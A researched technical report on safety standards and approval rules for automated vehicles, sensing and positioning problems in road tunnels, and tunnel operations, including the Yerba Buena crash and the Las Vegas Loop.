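ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could do so, and how easily a driver or others could control it. The three ratings together determine a level from A to D, with D the most demanding. A car without a driver usually gets the worst rating for control. For hazards at level D, a common target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours.

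Developers may meet a level-D requirement with two parts built to a lower level, but only if they show that the parts are sufficiently independent. The standard therefore requires them to look for causes that could make both parts fail. Its hardware target does not cover a lidar that has no fault but performs poorly in fog.

ISO 21448 fills that gap. It requires developers to identify functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, reduce the risk, and test the result against a criterion set in advance. They must address known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and they must continue monitoring after release.

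Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard that covers the whole safety argument for a vehicle with no human supervisor. It requires developers to write a safety case that supports each claim with stated reasoning and evidence, to have it independently assessed, and to collect measurements in service that can show when a claim was wrong. The standard lists many hazards and mistakes for developers to consider, but it sets no driving test or acceptable crash rate, so a company can follow it carefully and still choose a poor safety target.

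### Approval rules

Regulation 157 and the EU regulation require parts of this approach in vehicles before they can be sold. The version of Regulation 157 described below took effect in January 2023. A further change is on the agenda of a United Nations meeting in June 2026, according to the Council of the EU.

| | UN Regulation 157 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Level 3, up to 130 km/h, on divided roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists | Fully automated, in set areas, on set routes or for parking |
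| After a failure | Ask the driver to take over; stop if there is no response | Respond safely to a minor failure; stop if the system can no longer drive |
| Where to stop | Wherever the risk is lowest in the circumstances, or in the lane if the car cannot change lanes | The safest possible place, given traffic and the road |
| After a collision | Respond as traffic law requires, for example by stopping, and ask the driver to take over | Aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition |
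| Before driving on | After a fallback stop, a human must act | Self-checks or an operator must confirm that it is safe |

Regulation 157 also limits the car's maximum speed to what its sensors can handle in the current conditions, much as Lee proposed for fog. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes to reach a safer stopping place. The regulation's collision rule applies only to impacts that a competent and careful driver would recognise, so people could dispute whether it covers light ones.

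The EU rule comes closer to addressing the San Francisco crash, but it might not have prevented the dragging. Cruise's car stopped after the impact, and its attempt to pull over could count as a manoeuvre towards a minimal risk condition. The car might well have passed its self-checks, because the hardware was working. The performance requirements do not mention checking for a person under the car, which Koopman wants done before any further movement.

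The EU allows at most 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting that limit for automated parking. It leaves the general fallback rules unchanged but requires a parking system to go directly to a minimal risk condition if it detects that the vehicle is damaged.

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also extends to countries such as the United States, where, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026)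 explains, the government may adopt all or part of it or give written reasons for declining.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), these rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. A June proposal for the global text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers describe how a system responds to failures, whether by fallback, redundancy, different types of system or switching off functions. Relying less on pass-or-fail tests suits a technology that changes quickly, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on how well the authorities can judge a safety case.

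According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the new rules establish when a vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", but not how it should do so or where it should end up. Under the proposed guidance, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and the examples of stopping places range from the nearest parking space to the vehicle's own lane. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from April, noted that manufacturers would not have to report conflicts during the manoeuvre or stops completed in an unsafe place, a term the draft did not define. Unless the final text required these reports, regulators could miss some of the stops they most need to learn from, such as those that block a fire engine.

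### Hazards that nobody listed

A safety case can show that a car handles every hazard it lists, yet omit the hazard that later injures someone. Regulation 157 forbids a system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and the EU regulation requires it to handle all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios. Rules need some such limit because no manufacturer can prepare for everything. But Cruise's staff argued that their crash was unforeseeable, and a company can make the same argument after almost any unusual crash.

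Even defining "road user" involves choices. In May 2026, the experts drafting the UN rules considered a proposal to include animals. Some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision, although the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian behaviour.

Long checklists and independent reviewers help identify hazards that a system's designers may miss. Experience on the road also reveals hazards, but sometimes late, as with Waymo's cars and flooded roads. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) reasonably calls the new rules a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

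A written safety argument still has an advantage over a good driving record because critics can question its claims. If Cruise had published the claim that its software could always locate a person after hitting them, critics could have asked what would happen if the person was under the bumper.

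## Measurements of sensing and positioning in tunnels

A car in a road tunnel can lose its main source of position and its backup at the same time. Satellite signals do not reach the car underground. In Matos's experiment, matching lidar scans to a map kept Autoware on course when the satellite positions were wrong, but smooth tunnel walls make this matching unreliable.

A car that has lost its position can still keep to its lane by following the lane lines and the walls. But its position along the tunnel is the hardest part to measure, and it needs this to know how far ahead the next bend, slip road or emergency bay is.

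### Satellites, cameras and radar

Satellite reception worsens near a tunnel entrance because the hillside and retaining walls block part of the sky and reflect signals. The last fix before reception is lost may be metres out, and dead reckoning then carries that error through the tunnel.

Cameras have trouble where the light changes. A simple exposure control sets each image by the brightness of the previous one, so it lags behind a sudden change. *Bracketing Shows the Way* (2026) describes a test with a small vehicle in a short tunnel under a road. The vehicle drove at 4.3 m/s and took only four images a second, so it moved as far between images as a car at 32 m/s (115 km/h) with an ordinary camera. The jump in brightness at the exit disrupted the exposure control, while the more gradual change at the entrance did not. The lower image rate doesn't reproduce the motion blur at 32 m/s, which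 would be about seven times as great for the same exposure time. *JOCA* (2025) reports a similar problem in simulations, where a control based on the previous image often saturated the picture when the scene turned from dark to bright. Exposure methods that used machine learning avoided this.

Neither test measured how well a full-size car keeps its lane or detects obstacles at a portal. The entrance may be more dangerous than these results suggest. At 25 m/s, the car in the earlier example needs 65 m to stop, so it must detect a car stalled 10 m inside the tunnel while it is still 55 m outside. There, its camera has adjusted to daylight and the entrance is a dark patch in the image. Even if the camera recovered quickly after the car entered, the car would not have enough distance left to stop.

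Radar doesn't need light, but reflections off tunnel walls (multipath) can make it detect ghost objects that aren't there. If a radar and a car 50 m ahead are both 3 m from a smooth wall, a ghost car appears 6 m to the side of the real one, which is 3 m behind the wall. Software can delete this ghost if it has the wall's position. *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (2024), which is not specific to tunnels, notes that vertical walls easily cause such false detections. In a tunnel, waves can also bounce between the walls, the road and other vehicles, and *Ghost Points Matter* (2025) explains that this scatters ghosts over many positions. The same study uses the ghosts to detect vehicles hidden behind others, by tracing the reflections back to them.

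### Why a smooth tube hides forward motion

Software estimates how far a car has moved by looking for the shift that best aligns two lidar scans. A point on a flat wall shows only movement towards or away from that wall, so the side walls fix the car's sideways position and the road surface fixes its height. But in a smooth, straight tunnel, the scans align just as well after one is shifted 5 m forwards, so they can't determine the distance travelled, a problem engineers call degeneracy.

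The software chooses the shift t that minimises

E(t) = Σ (n_i · t − d_i)²

where d_i is the gap between point i and the matching surface in the earlier scan, and n_i is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to that surface. A side wall's arrow points across the tunnel, so forward movement does not change its terms at all.

Suppose 980 points lie on the side walls, 20 lie on surfaces that face along the tunnel, such as the ends of niches, and each measurement is off by about 3 cm. The sideways uncertainty is then 3/√980, or 0.1 cm, and the forward uncertainty is 3/√20, or 0.7 cm. Even 0.7 cm would be excellent, but many of the 20 points are unreliable because they belong to moving vehicles or to identical lamps and niches, which the software can mistake for one another.

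Software can detect the weak direction and avoid correcting the position along it. According to *Degeneracy-Orthogonal Geometric Constraints for LiDAR SLAM* (2026), this keeps the estimate stable but adds no information about forward movement, which must come from another source.

### How far dead reckoning drifts

Wheel sensors are the obvious way to track a car's position in a tunnel. If a tyre is slightly worn or underinflated and the measured distance is 1% out, the car's estimated position is 10 m out after 1 km. Over the same distance, a constant heading error of 0.1 degrees puts the estimate 1.7 m to the side, about half a lane. The car can correct the sideways error using the walls and lane lines, but a smooth tunnel has no features it can use to correct the 10 m error along the road.

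Heading errors also grow with time. *Odyssey* (Kurda, Steuernagel and colleagues, 2025) lists drifts of 10 to 18 degrees an hour for the gyroscopes used in several public driving datasets. At a steady 10 degrees an hour, the estimated position of a car that covers 1 km in 40 seconds ends up about 1 m too far to one side. In a traffic jam at a tenth of that speed, the same kilometre takes 400 seconds and the error reaches about 10 m.

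Drift on a real road can be far worse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Constrained Robust Fusion Estimation for MEMS/GNSS Integrated Navigation of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, drove a Xiaomi car through a spiral motorway tunnel in China. In the longest test, when the car used only inertial and wheel sensors, its estimated position strayed from the mapped route by 143 m on average and 386 m at most. The typical heading error was 3.5 degrees, enough to put a car about 60 m off to the side for every kilometre driven.

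The researchers then corrected the position by fitting the shape of the recently estimated path to the shape of the route on the map. The software skipped a correction if the two shapes or headings disagreed, and limited the size of the corrections it made. The average deviation fell to 0.7 m and the largest to 23 m.

Those figures may overstate the method's accuracy because they measure only the distance from the route. An estimate 50 m too far along the road would count as having no error. The method also relies on bends in the road, so a spiral tunnel is a favourable place to test it. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that it may be less reliable on long straight roads, where one stretch has the same shape as the next.

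### Lidar and radar in road tunnels

Kurda and colleagues drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar three times through the same short city tunnel. They compared four methods of estimating the car's movement, and also tested them in parking garages, which, like the tunnel, have no satellite reception.

| Drive | Lidar only (KISS-ICP) | Lidar only (MAD-ICP) | Lidar and inertial sensors | Lidar and street map |
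|---|---|---|---|---|
| City tunnel, first run | 18.8 m | 21.9 m | 16.8 m | 3.9 m |
| City tunnel, second run | 10.9 m | 19.3 m | 1.8 m | 1.0 m |
| City tunnel, third run | 1.6 m | 2.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.9 m |
| Multi-storey garage, average of three | 1.0 m | 0.9 m | 0.9 m | 0.6 m |

The figures are errors per 100 m driven. They were normal in the garage, so losing the satellite signal did not cause the lidar methods to fail. In the first tunnel run, all four failed while the car was accelerating in stop-and-go traffic. The vehicles around it moved off together, and the software matched its scans to them instead of the walls. When most of what the lidar can match moves with the car, the car seems to be standing still. Two of the methods also failed in light traffic, in one of three runs through a longer motorway tunnel.

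The researchers measured these errors with a ring laser gyroscope that drifts 800 times more slowly than the automotive one on the roof. In the garages, its position estimate drifted by 0.067% of the distance travelled, or 30 cm in 450 m. Dead reckoning can therefore be very accurate, but this result came from equipment meant for precise navigation and surveying, which ordinary cars do not carry.

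A cheaper option may be to measure speed directly. Some newer lidars detect the change in frequency of each echo, as radars do. For a stationary point at an angle θ from the direction of travel, the measured closing speed is v cos θ, where v is the car's speed. At 20 m/s, a spot on the wall 10 degrees off to the side approaches at 19.7 m/s. This works however smooth the wall is, because the software doesn't need to recognise the spot again in the next scan.

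In *Boreas Road Trip*, Lisus, Papais and colleagues (2026) tested positioning by driving a road car ten times along a 1.9 km route that included a tunnel. They counted a run as successful if the estimated position drifted by less than 3% of the distance driven.

| Method | Drift in suburbs | Drift on tunnel route | Successful tunnel runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching lidar scans | 0.15% | 2.03% | 8 of 10 |
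| Matching radar scans | 0.36% | 1.25% | 9 of 10 |
| Radar with speed measurement | 0.20% | 0.35% | 10 of 10 |
| Lidar with speed measurement | 0.37% | 0.34% | 8 of 10 |

Measuring speed removes most of the extra drift, though the lidar version still failed twice. The averages leave out failed runs. They probably also understate the drift underground, because in one typical run the car was without satellite signals for only about 50 seconds, roughly a quarter of the average driving time. The comparison favours the speed-measuring radar, because the researchers developed its software on early data from the same project. None of the methods used the car's wheel sensor, which could have limited the drift of the weaker methods.

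Lisus and colleagues also tried to locate the car on a map recorded on an earlier drive. Lidar kept the error below 3 m in all nine suburban runs but in none of the eight tunnel runs. Radar did so in six of the eight tunnel runs, with typical errors of 0.89 m along the road and 0.10 m across it. The larger error along the road is expected from the tunnel's geometry. The reason radar did better than the more detailed lidar is less clear. Metal fittings on the walls may stand out more in radar data, but the radar tested also rotated to scan all around the car, unlike the small fixed units on most cars.

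*FMCW-LIO* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive figures for speed-measuring lidar, from tests in an 850 m pedestrian tunnel in Macau. The researchers moved the same model of lidar through the tunnel by hand and on a wheeled platform at up to 7 m/s. Conventional lidar methods failed or drifted badly in most runs. The new method combined speed measurements with scan matching and inertial data, and after a 1.7 km round trip its position estimate was only 2 cm from the starting point. But a round trip can hide errors. If the software overestimates every distance by 0.1%, the return leg cancels the 85 cm error from the outward leg. The average error along the way was 13 cm, measured against a path that the researchers reconstructed afterwards from the lidar data. The road test in *Boreas Road Trip*, with an error of over 3 m per kilometre, is a safer guide to how well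 the technology would work in a car, although its software used speed measurements without scan matching.

Cameras can also help by tracking stains and joints on a wall that is geometrically smooth. *DGV-DLIVO* (2026) uses images mainly for the direction in which lidar is weak. It was tested in the spillway tunnels of hydropower plants, with equipment pointed at the wall. But a car's cameras mostly face forwards, and a nearby wall would blur at motorway speed.

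### When smoke or dust fills the tunnel

Smoke and dust, like fog, degrade cameras and lidar at the same time but hardly affect radar. Thermal cameras, which form images from the heat objects give off, can also work in smoke and darkness.

In *Thermal-LiDAR Fusion for Robust Tunnel Localization in GNSS-Denied and Low-Visibility Conditions*, Schichler, Festlo and colleagues (2025) combined a thermal camera with lidar. They tested the pair in a simulated copy of an Austrian research tunnel, switching sensors off to imitate failures. Even a lidar method designed for long corridors had difficulty. The thermal camera added information, but a single camera cannot measure distance, so its estimates of the vehicle's speed were wrong. After about ten minutes, the estimated heading had also drifted a long way. The researchers promise accurate positioning in the abstract, but more realistically acknowledge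 in the discussion that the method falls short of precise positioning in difficult surroundings. Adding wheel or inertial sensors, which they left out of the test, would probably help more than further work on the images.

Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, used real smoke to test a ground robot in underground tunnels. The robot had one position estimate from lidar and another from radar, each supported by inertial data. A neural network learned what lidar data look like in clean air, using measures such as the number of points, their spread and their brightness. The robot switched to the radar estimate when new lidar data differed too much from that pattern or when no lidar scan had arrived for 1.5 seconds.

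In one smoky run, the robot switched after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the lidar data stopped. Without the measures of the number and position of lidar points, it switched only 5 seconds before the data stopped. The early switch mattered because the lidar estimate later diverged by about 18 km. An error of 10 m would be harder to notice than one that large and could still put a car in the wrong place.

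The robot's combined estimate stayed within a typical 1.1 m of the radar estimate. This is a poor measure of accuracy, because the two were identical by design after the switch and the researchers had no independent measurement of the robot's true path. The whole difference came from the 28% of the run in which the combined estimate relied on lidar, when the two must have disagreed by roughly 2.1 m. In clean air they disagreed by 6.5 cm, so the lidar estimate had probably begun to go wrong before the switch. A car would need a quicker timer, because at 25 m/s it travels 37 m in 1.5 seconds.

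### Beacons, markings and fibre

Tunnel operators can install ultra-wideband beacons to serve as the landmarks that the walls lack. The beacons send very short radio pulses, and a receiver on the vehicle calculates its distance to each beacon from the travel time. This complements lidar well because most beacons in a tunnel are far ahead or behind, so the distance to them changes almost metre for metre as the vehicle moves forward.

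*Anti-degenerated UWB-LiDAR Localization for Automatic Road Roller in Tunnel* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of a road roller driven through three tunnels with beacons along one side. The software located the roller with lidar, except in the one direction lidar could not measure reliably, where it used the beacons. Typical errors were 8 to 12 cm, and the largest were 33 to 60 cm. An earlier method that also used beacons had typical errors of 18 to 22 cm. In two of the tunnels, most of the improvement came from giving less weight to beacons whose own positions were uncertain. Giving extra weight to the fire-hydrant niches in the walls reduced the error by less than 1 cm.

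This is the best accuracy along the tunnel from any of these tests on a full-size vehicle, but the conditions were easy. A road roller moves slowly, and a tunnel reserved for construction has no lorries to block the signals. Shen and colleagues also measured the errors against a path from lidar scans that they had aligned by hand. The errors would probably be larger on a busy road, but even errors ten times as large would be small enough for finding an emergency bay.

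*Towards 6G Single-Anchor Vehicle Localization Exploiting Radio-Reflective Road Markings in Tunnel Environments* (2026) proposes a cheaper layout with a single radio transmitter and road markings that reflect its signal. In simulation, large errors were more likely without the markings, and errors increased when the vehicle weaved. Dirt, wear and heavy traffic would be harder conditions for the markings than those simulated.

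*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (Saad Saoud, Rakha and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no experimental results, proposes tracking vehicles with equipment installed in the tunnel. An optical fibre along the road would pick up the vibration of passing vehicles and follow each one continuously, but could not identify them. Cameras at intervals would identify the vehicles and their lanes. A computer in the tunnel would combine these tracks with the satellite fix from the entrance and send each car its position, an uncertainty estimate and an expiry time for the message. The expiry time is essential because a moving car's position is soon out of date.

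The paper is most useful for its list of ways such a system could fail. If the system swaps the identities of two cars in dense traffic, each car receives the other's position, but both paths still look smooth. A truck's vibration can hide a motorcycle beside it. Average position error would reveal neither problem, so the paper proposes that trials count such mistakes separately. It also proposes testing first on recorded data, then in a controlled tunnel, before any trial in mixed traffic.

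Their proposal also covers the tunnel exit, where reflections may make the first satellite fix wrong. The car would accept satellite positions again only after several in a row agreed with its own estimate, allowing for the uncertainty of both. Suppose the car's estimate is uncertain by 5 m, the satellite fix by 3 m, and they differ by 30 m. The test value is 30² / (5² + 3²), or about 26. If the stated uncertainties are right, a correct fix would exceed the limit of 6.6 only 1% of the time, so the car would reject this one. But if the car has drifted 30 m in the tunnel while still reporting an uncertainty of 5 m, the same test rejects a correct satellite position and keeps the car's wrong estimate.

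## Operating automated vehicles in tunnels

On an open motorway, a car that can no longer drive normally can often stop on the hard shoulder. Many tunnels have no shoulder, so the car has to stop in a traffic lane. Drivers behind may not see it until they come round a bend, and the tunnel walls leave them little room to swerve.

### Why stopping is riskier underground

A driver travelling at 25 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² must notice a stationary car from 90 m away to avoid hitting it. If the car ahead is still moving at 10 m/s, 41 m is enough. A faulty car that can still steer and detect obstacles a short distance ahead is therefore usually safer driving slowly to the exit than stopping.

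The risk of fire is another reason for automated vehicles to drive out of a tunnel rather than stop inside it. Many one-way tunnels have fans that blow air in the direction of traffic. In a fire, these push the smoke forwards and keep the air clear for people stuck behind the fire. This works only if the vehicles ahead of the fire can drive out. A robotaxi that has stopped ahead of the fire to wait for an answer from remote staff will be in the smoke, as will any cars trapped between the robotaxi and the fire.

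Suppose a car stops just ahead of a fire, 190 m from the exit, and the air carries smoke toward the exit at 2 m/s. The smoke reaches the exit in 95 seconds. A passenger walking at 1 m/s takes more than three minutes to get there, while a car moving at 10 m/s takes 19 seconds.

The car may also be unable to call for help, because rock and concrete block mobile signals unless the tunnel has antennas inside. Without a connection, the car must respond without outside help. Stopping is still right if the steering has failed, or if there is a fire, a wreck or people on foot ahead. A car that drives on regardless could hit people trying to escape.

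### The Yerba Buena pile-up

The Yerba Buena tunnel carries Interstate 80 through an island in the middle of San Francisco's Bay Bridge. Around midday on 24 November 2022, a Tesla Model S travelling through it at about 55 mph (89 km/h) moved into the far-left lane and braked abruptly. Eight vehicles crashed, injuring nine people, including a two-year-old, and closing two lanes for about 90 minutes.

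The driver told police that Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, a Level 2 system, had been driving, according to CNN's *Tesla ‘full self-driving’ triggered an eight-car crash, a driver tells police* (2022). Surveillance video obtained by The Intercept confirms the lane change and the braking but can't show whether a person or the software was in control. The California Highway Patrol said it could not confirm that the software was active, and that Tesla would have that information.

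NHTSA's crash data, released in January 2023, list a driver assistance system as in use within 30 seconds of the crash. This supports the driver's account but does not prove it, because 30 seconds is the threshold for reporting a crash, and the system could have been off by the time the car braked. NHTSA was already investigating hundreds of complaints about Teslas braking without warning, but there is no public explanation of why this one did. It is unclear whether anything about the tunnel, such as its lighting, played a part.

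The pile-up is easier to explain than the braking. If a following driver brakes as hard as the car ahead but starts later, the gap shrinks by the drop in speed multiplied by the delay. CNN reports that the Tesla slowed to about 20 mph, a drop of 15.6 m/s. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by 23 m. A driver following one second behind at 55 mph has a gap of 25 m, and the Tesla had just changed lanes, which may have left the driver behind it with less. The police report also describes the car as "slowing to a stop", in which case the gap would shrink by 37 m. A car that hits the one in front stops more abruptly than its brakes could stop it, so the next driver needs an even longer gap.

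The Tesla's driver had little time to intervene. A car braking at 6 m/s² slows from 55 to 20 mph in 2.6 seconds. A driver who took two seconds to realise that the braking was unnecessary could have prevented only the last 0.6 seconds of it.

### The Las Vegas tunnels

The Boring Company, a tunnelling firm founded by Elon Musk, has carried passengers in Teslas beneath the Las Vegas area since 2021. Its system, the Vegas Loop, consists mainly of one-way, single-lane tunnels. Steve Hill, who heads the local convention authority, called them a "much easier environment" for automated driving than open roads, because the company controls who and what enters. This keeps out the fast mixed traffic that made the Yerba Buena crash so severe, as well as most cyclists, pedestrians and animals, though there have been trespassers.

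*Tesla self-driving cars are being tested in Boring Co. tunnels* (Mathews, 2025) reports that testing began in late 2024 without passengers. The cars used the same Full Self-Driving software that Tesla sells to the public, and a Boring Company employee sat in the driver's seat. By August 2025 there had been no accidents, but Hill said the employees had "periodically" needed to take control. He also said the rock walls and bright coloured lights created odd lighting for Tesla's cameras.

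Without the number of interventions and the miles driven, "periodically" could mean once an hour or once a month. The causes of the interventions also matter, because taking over when a car hesitates at a station is much less worrying than taking over when it brakes at full speed inside a tunnel.

According to heise's *Elon Musk's Vegas Loop*, a journalist who rode through the tunnels before the passenger trials noticed that the car's display often showed oncoming vehicles, including trucks, that did not exist. A human was driving, so it is unclear whether the software would have braked for them. Tesla says it has fixed the problem. One possible remedy is to have the software ignore oncoming traffic in a one-way tunnel, but it would then also ignore a real car that was reversing or driving the wrong way.

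The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Boring Co. Vegas Loop* reports that the company began offering passengers self-driving rides with a safety driver in October 2025, but only between one convention hall and the Encore hotel. Tesla North's *Boring Company Testing Tesla FSD at Las Vegas Loop* (2025) quotes Musk promising that month that the cars would be driverless "in a month or two." The cars still had human drivers in June 2026, according to a vendor's blog, Basenor's *Boring Company's Vegas Loop Runs on AI and Just Two Operators*. The company appears not to have started driverless service by early December.

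The Loop has continued to grow, and had carried more than four million passengers by September 2026, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Boring Company raises $3B at $23B valuation, led by UAE*. As of 20 November, Clark County had not certified a two-mile extension, according to Focal News' *Boring Co.'s Vegas Loop Paradise Road Expansion Not Approved* (2026). Because people drove the cars slowly through the tunnels, these trips provide very little evidence about the software.

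Driverless cars reached the streets above the tunnels first. In August 2026, the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) approved paid driverless services by Tesla, Waymo and a third company in Clark County. Waymo opened its Las Vegas service to the public the following month (Popa, 2026).

The delay in removing safety drivers weakens the idea that a closed, simple route makes driverless operation easy. The remaining hazards, such as a breakdown or a fire, are rare, so ordinary trips provide almost no practice in handling them. The delay doesn't show that tunnels are harder than streets, however, because Waymo uses different software and more kinds of sensor, and it had years of driverless experience elsewhere. Hill's authority also wants proof of safety, and probably a consultant's opinion, before the safety drivers leave.

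### Clark County's tunnel ordinance

The Loop began under fairly light supervision. ProPublica reports that, because it is privately operated and receives no federal money, it avoided the exhaustive reviews other cities demanded. On 19 May 2026, Clark County's commissioners unanimously passed *Ordinance No. 5377* (2026), which sets detailed safety rules for single-lane tunnels and took effect on 1 July. Its main requirements that bear on automated cars are these.

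| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Automated vehicles | Review by the fire and building departments, then approval by the county manager |
| Exits | At most 381 m apart; up to 548 m if the operator supplies special fire-service vehicles; up to 762 m with those vehicles and either refuges or passages to a parallel tunnel |
| Space beside the car | 61 cm at floor level, widening to 76 cm at about head height and narrowing above |
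| Fire detection | Smoke, heat and carbon monoxide detectors, plus a heat-sensing optical fibre |
| Ventilation | Breathable, passable air along the escape route within two minutes of the fans starting, for at least two hours |
| Control | Two control centres, staffed at all times |
| Evacuation | An approved plan for the vehicles, which staff must carry out immediately after a fire or carbon monoxide alarm |

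The county also sets an 8-megawatt limit on the fire a passenger car can produce and bans petrol and diesel cars from carrying passengers. The Boring Company points out on the City of Las Vegas website that its tunnels have no electrified third rail, which makes evacuation safer. This removes the risk of electrocution, but smoke is the greater danger in a car fire.

The approval rule lets officials reject automated cars but sets no standard for how the cars drive. It doesn't specify how a car should respond to a failed camera, how often it may stop without good reason, or whether it should leave the tunnel before stopping. Officials could decide these points when they review a vehicle or its evacuation plan. They can then adapt as the technology changes, but an outsider can't tell how strict they will be.

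Unnecessary stops matter so much because the width rule leaves enough room for a person to pass a stopped car, but not enough for another car. If cars ran ten seconds apart, a two-minute stop, common among Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout, would hold up 12 of them. The control centre can prevent more cars from entering if its operators notice the stop quickly. Basenor reports that only two operators run the centre, with software that flags anything unusual on the cameras. They could probably manage one stalled car, but might struggle to guide a dozen driverless cars and their passengers during a fire.

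Smoke also limits how fast a car can drive out. The county regards air as fit for escape if people can see 9.1 m, the temperature is below 60°C and carbon monoxide is below 400 parts per million. With 9.1 m of visibility, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car can stop within the visible distance only if it drives no faster than about 28 km/h. This is still several times walking speed, but passengers from other cars may be walking in the same narrow lane, and a camera's range in smoke may be shorter than a person's.

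### Rules for ordinary road tunnels

Public roads lack the Loop's control over who enters. An automated car's operational design domain largely determines whether it may use a tunnel. The domain could exclude all tunnels, include only those the company has mapped and tested, or include any tunnel on a permitted road. Nevada's permits, for example, limit each company to an approved domain.

A robotaxi that is not allowed to drive itself in tunnels can take another route, but a Level 3 car with the same restriction must return control to its driver before the entrance. If the car requests the takeover late, the driver has to take over just as the light changes and the lanes narrow. The system should therefore make the request well before the last place where the car could stop safely.

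If an automated vehicle is designed to operate in tunnels, the fallback rules in UN Regulation 157 may cause it to stop in a bad place. At 80 km/h, a car that waits the minimum 10 seconds for its driver to take over and then brakes at 4 m/s² stops about 280 m after the first takeover request. It would clear a short tunnel but could stop in the middle of a long one. Because the 10 seconds are only a minimum, a manufacturer could have the car continue to the exit if its remaining sensors work well enough.

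In *Autonomous Vehicles in Road Tunnels* (2023), a master's thesis at the University of Stavanger in Norway, Malik reviewed the literature and found an "acute scarcity" of academic work on bringing automated vehicles into road tunnels, especially on the risks of operating them. Malik lists sensor problems, roadworks, poor communication with tunnel equipment and unpredictable human behaviour as hazards, but also suggests that automated cars could make tunnels safer by reducing human error. Both the hazards and the benefit are plausible, but they come from a literature review, not from trials in tunnels.

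### Measures for operators and road authorities

Road authorities and fleet operators can reduce the risk in several ways, but few have been tried with automated cars in a working tunnel.

| Measure | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Enter only with healthy sensors | Perception tests show how badly detection can suffer without a sensor | Untested at tunnel entrances |
| Lower the speed limit | Shorter stopping distances | Clark County sets limits for the Loop |
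| Drive to an exit or lay-by before stopping | Follows from stopping distances and the spread of smoke | Reasoned, not tested |
| Position from radio beacons | Typical errors of 8 to 12 cm for a slow road roller | Tested in tunnels without traffic |
| Position from optical fibre and cameras | No experimental results | Proposal only |
| Warn drivers at the entrance and inside | No measured effect on automated cars | Clark County requires visual alarms |
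| Close the lane or tunnel | Automated cars have entered closed lanes on open roads | Clark County requires backup power for closures |
| Provide fire-service access | One joint exercise, without published timings | Required by Clark County for longer gaps between exits |

A health check before the tunnel entrance is useful because the car can still pull over or take another route. At 25 m/s, a car braking gently at 4 m/s² needs about 90 m to stop, including the reaction time, so the check must finish at least that far before the last lay-by. False alarms would be a problem on a busy road. If 10,000 automated cars used a tunnel each day and the check wrongly rejected 1% of them, 100 healthy cars a day would pull over or turn off. Diverting them at an earlier junction would be better than letting them queue at the entrance. A sensor could also fail soon after the car passes the check.

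Lowering the speed limit for everyone protects against failures that no check catches. At 35 mph (56 km/h), roughly the Loop's normal speed, a driver needs to notice a stopped car from about 44 m away, half the distance needed at 90 km/h. A lower limit also makes the journey slower for everyone, including drivers whose cars never fail. Slowing only the automated cars would delay fewer people, but it would create the differences in speed that cause rear-end crashes.

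Driving to an exit or lay-by is the best response to many sensor faults. At 10 m/s, a car needs only about 13 m of clear detection range and covers a kilometre in 100 seconds. To find a lay-by, it also needs to know roughly where it is along the tunnel, which is the direction in which lidar positioning is least accurate. In the Loop, the county ordinance requires signs every 25 m that show the position within the tunnel and the distance to the exits. The county intends them for people on foot, but a car's camera could in principle read them too, unless smoke hides them.

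Warnings and lane closures work only if someone detects the stopped car quickly. A car could report its own stop, but a tunnel also needs cameras or other detectors in case the car has lost its connection or failed to detect the problem. Automated cars approaching from behind must also obey the closure. Given Waymo's recalls over closed lanes, a tunnel operator should not assume that a driverless car will respond to a closed lane as a person would. Sending closure notices directly to each company's control room would provide a second route.

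Firefighters need a way to reach and move a stranded car. Clark County requires the Vegas Loop's operator to pay for a special fire-service vehicle for each stretch of tunnel where exits are more than 381 m apart, plus a spare. Fire crews and the operator held a rescue exercise in a tunnel on 17 June 2026, according to Basenor's *Boring Company and Clark County Fire Drill Inside Vegas Loop Tunnel*. A useful next exercise would include a driverless car that has lost its connection and won't move. Firefighters can sometimes drive around a stranded robotaxi on a street, but in a single-lane tunnel they would have to approach from the other end, push the car out or continue on foot.

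Removing the driver also removes the person who would lead an evacuation. A Loop driver can smell smoke, tell passengers which way to walk and help someone out of a wheelchair. In a driverless car, the control centre has to give directions through a loudspeaker. The doors also have to unlock even if the car's computer has failed. Some passengers will need physical help, which remote staff cannot give.
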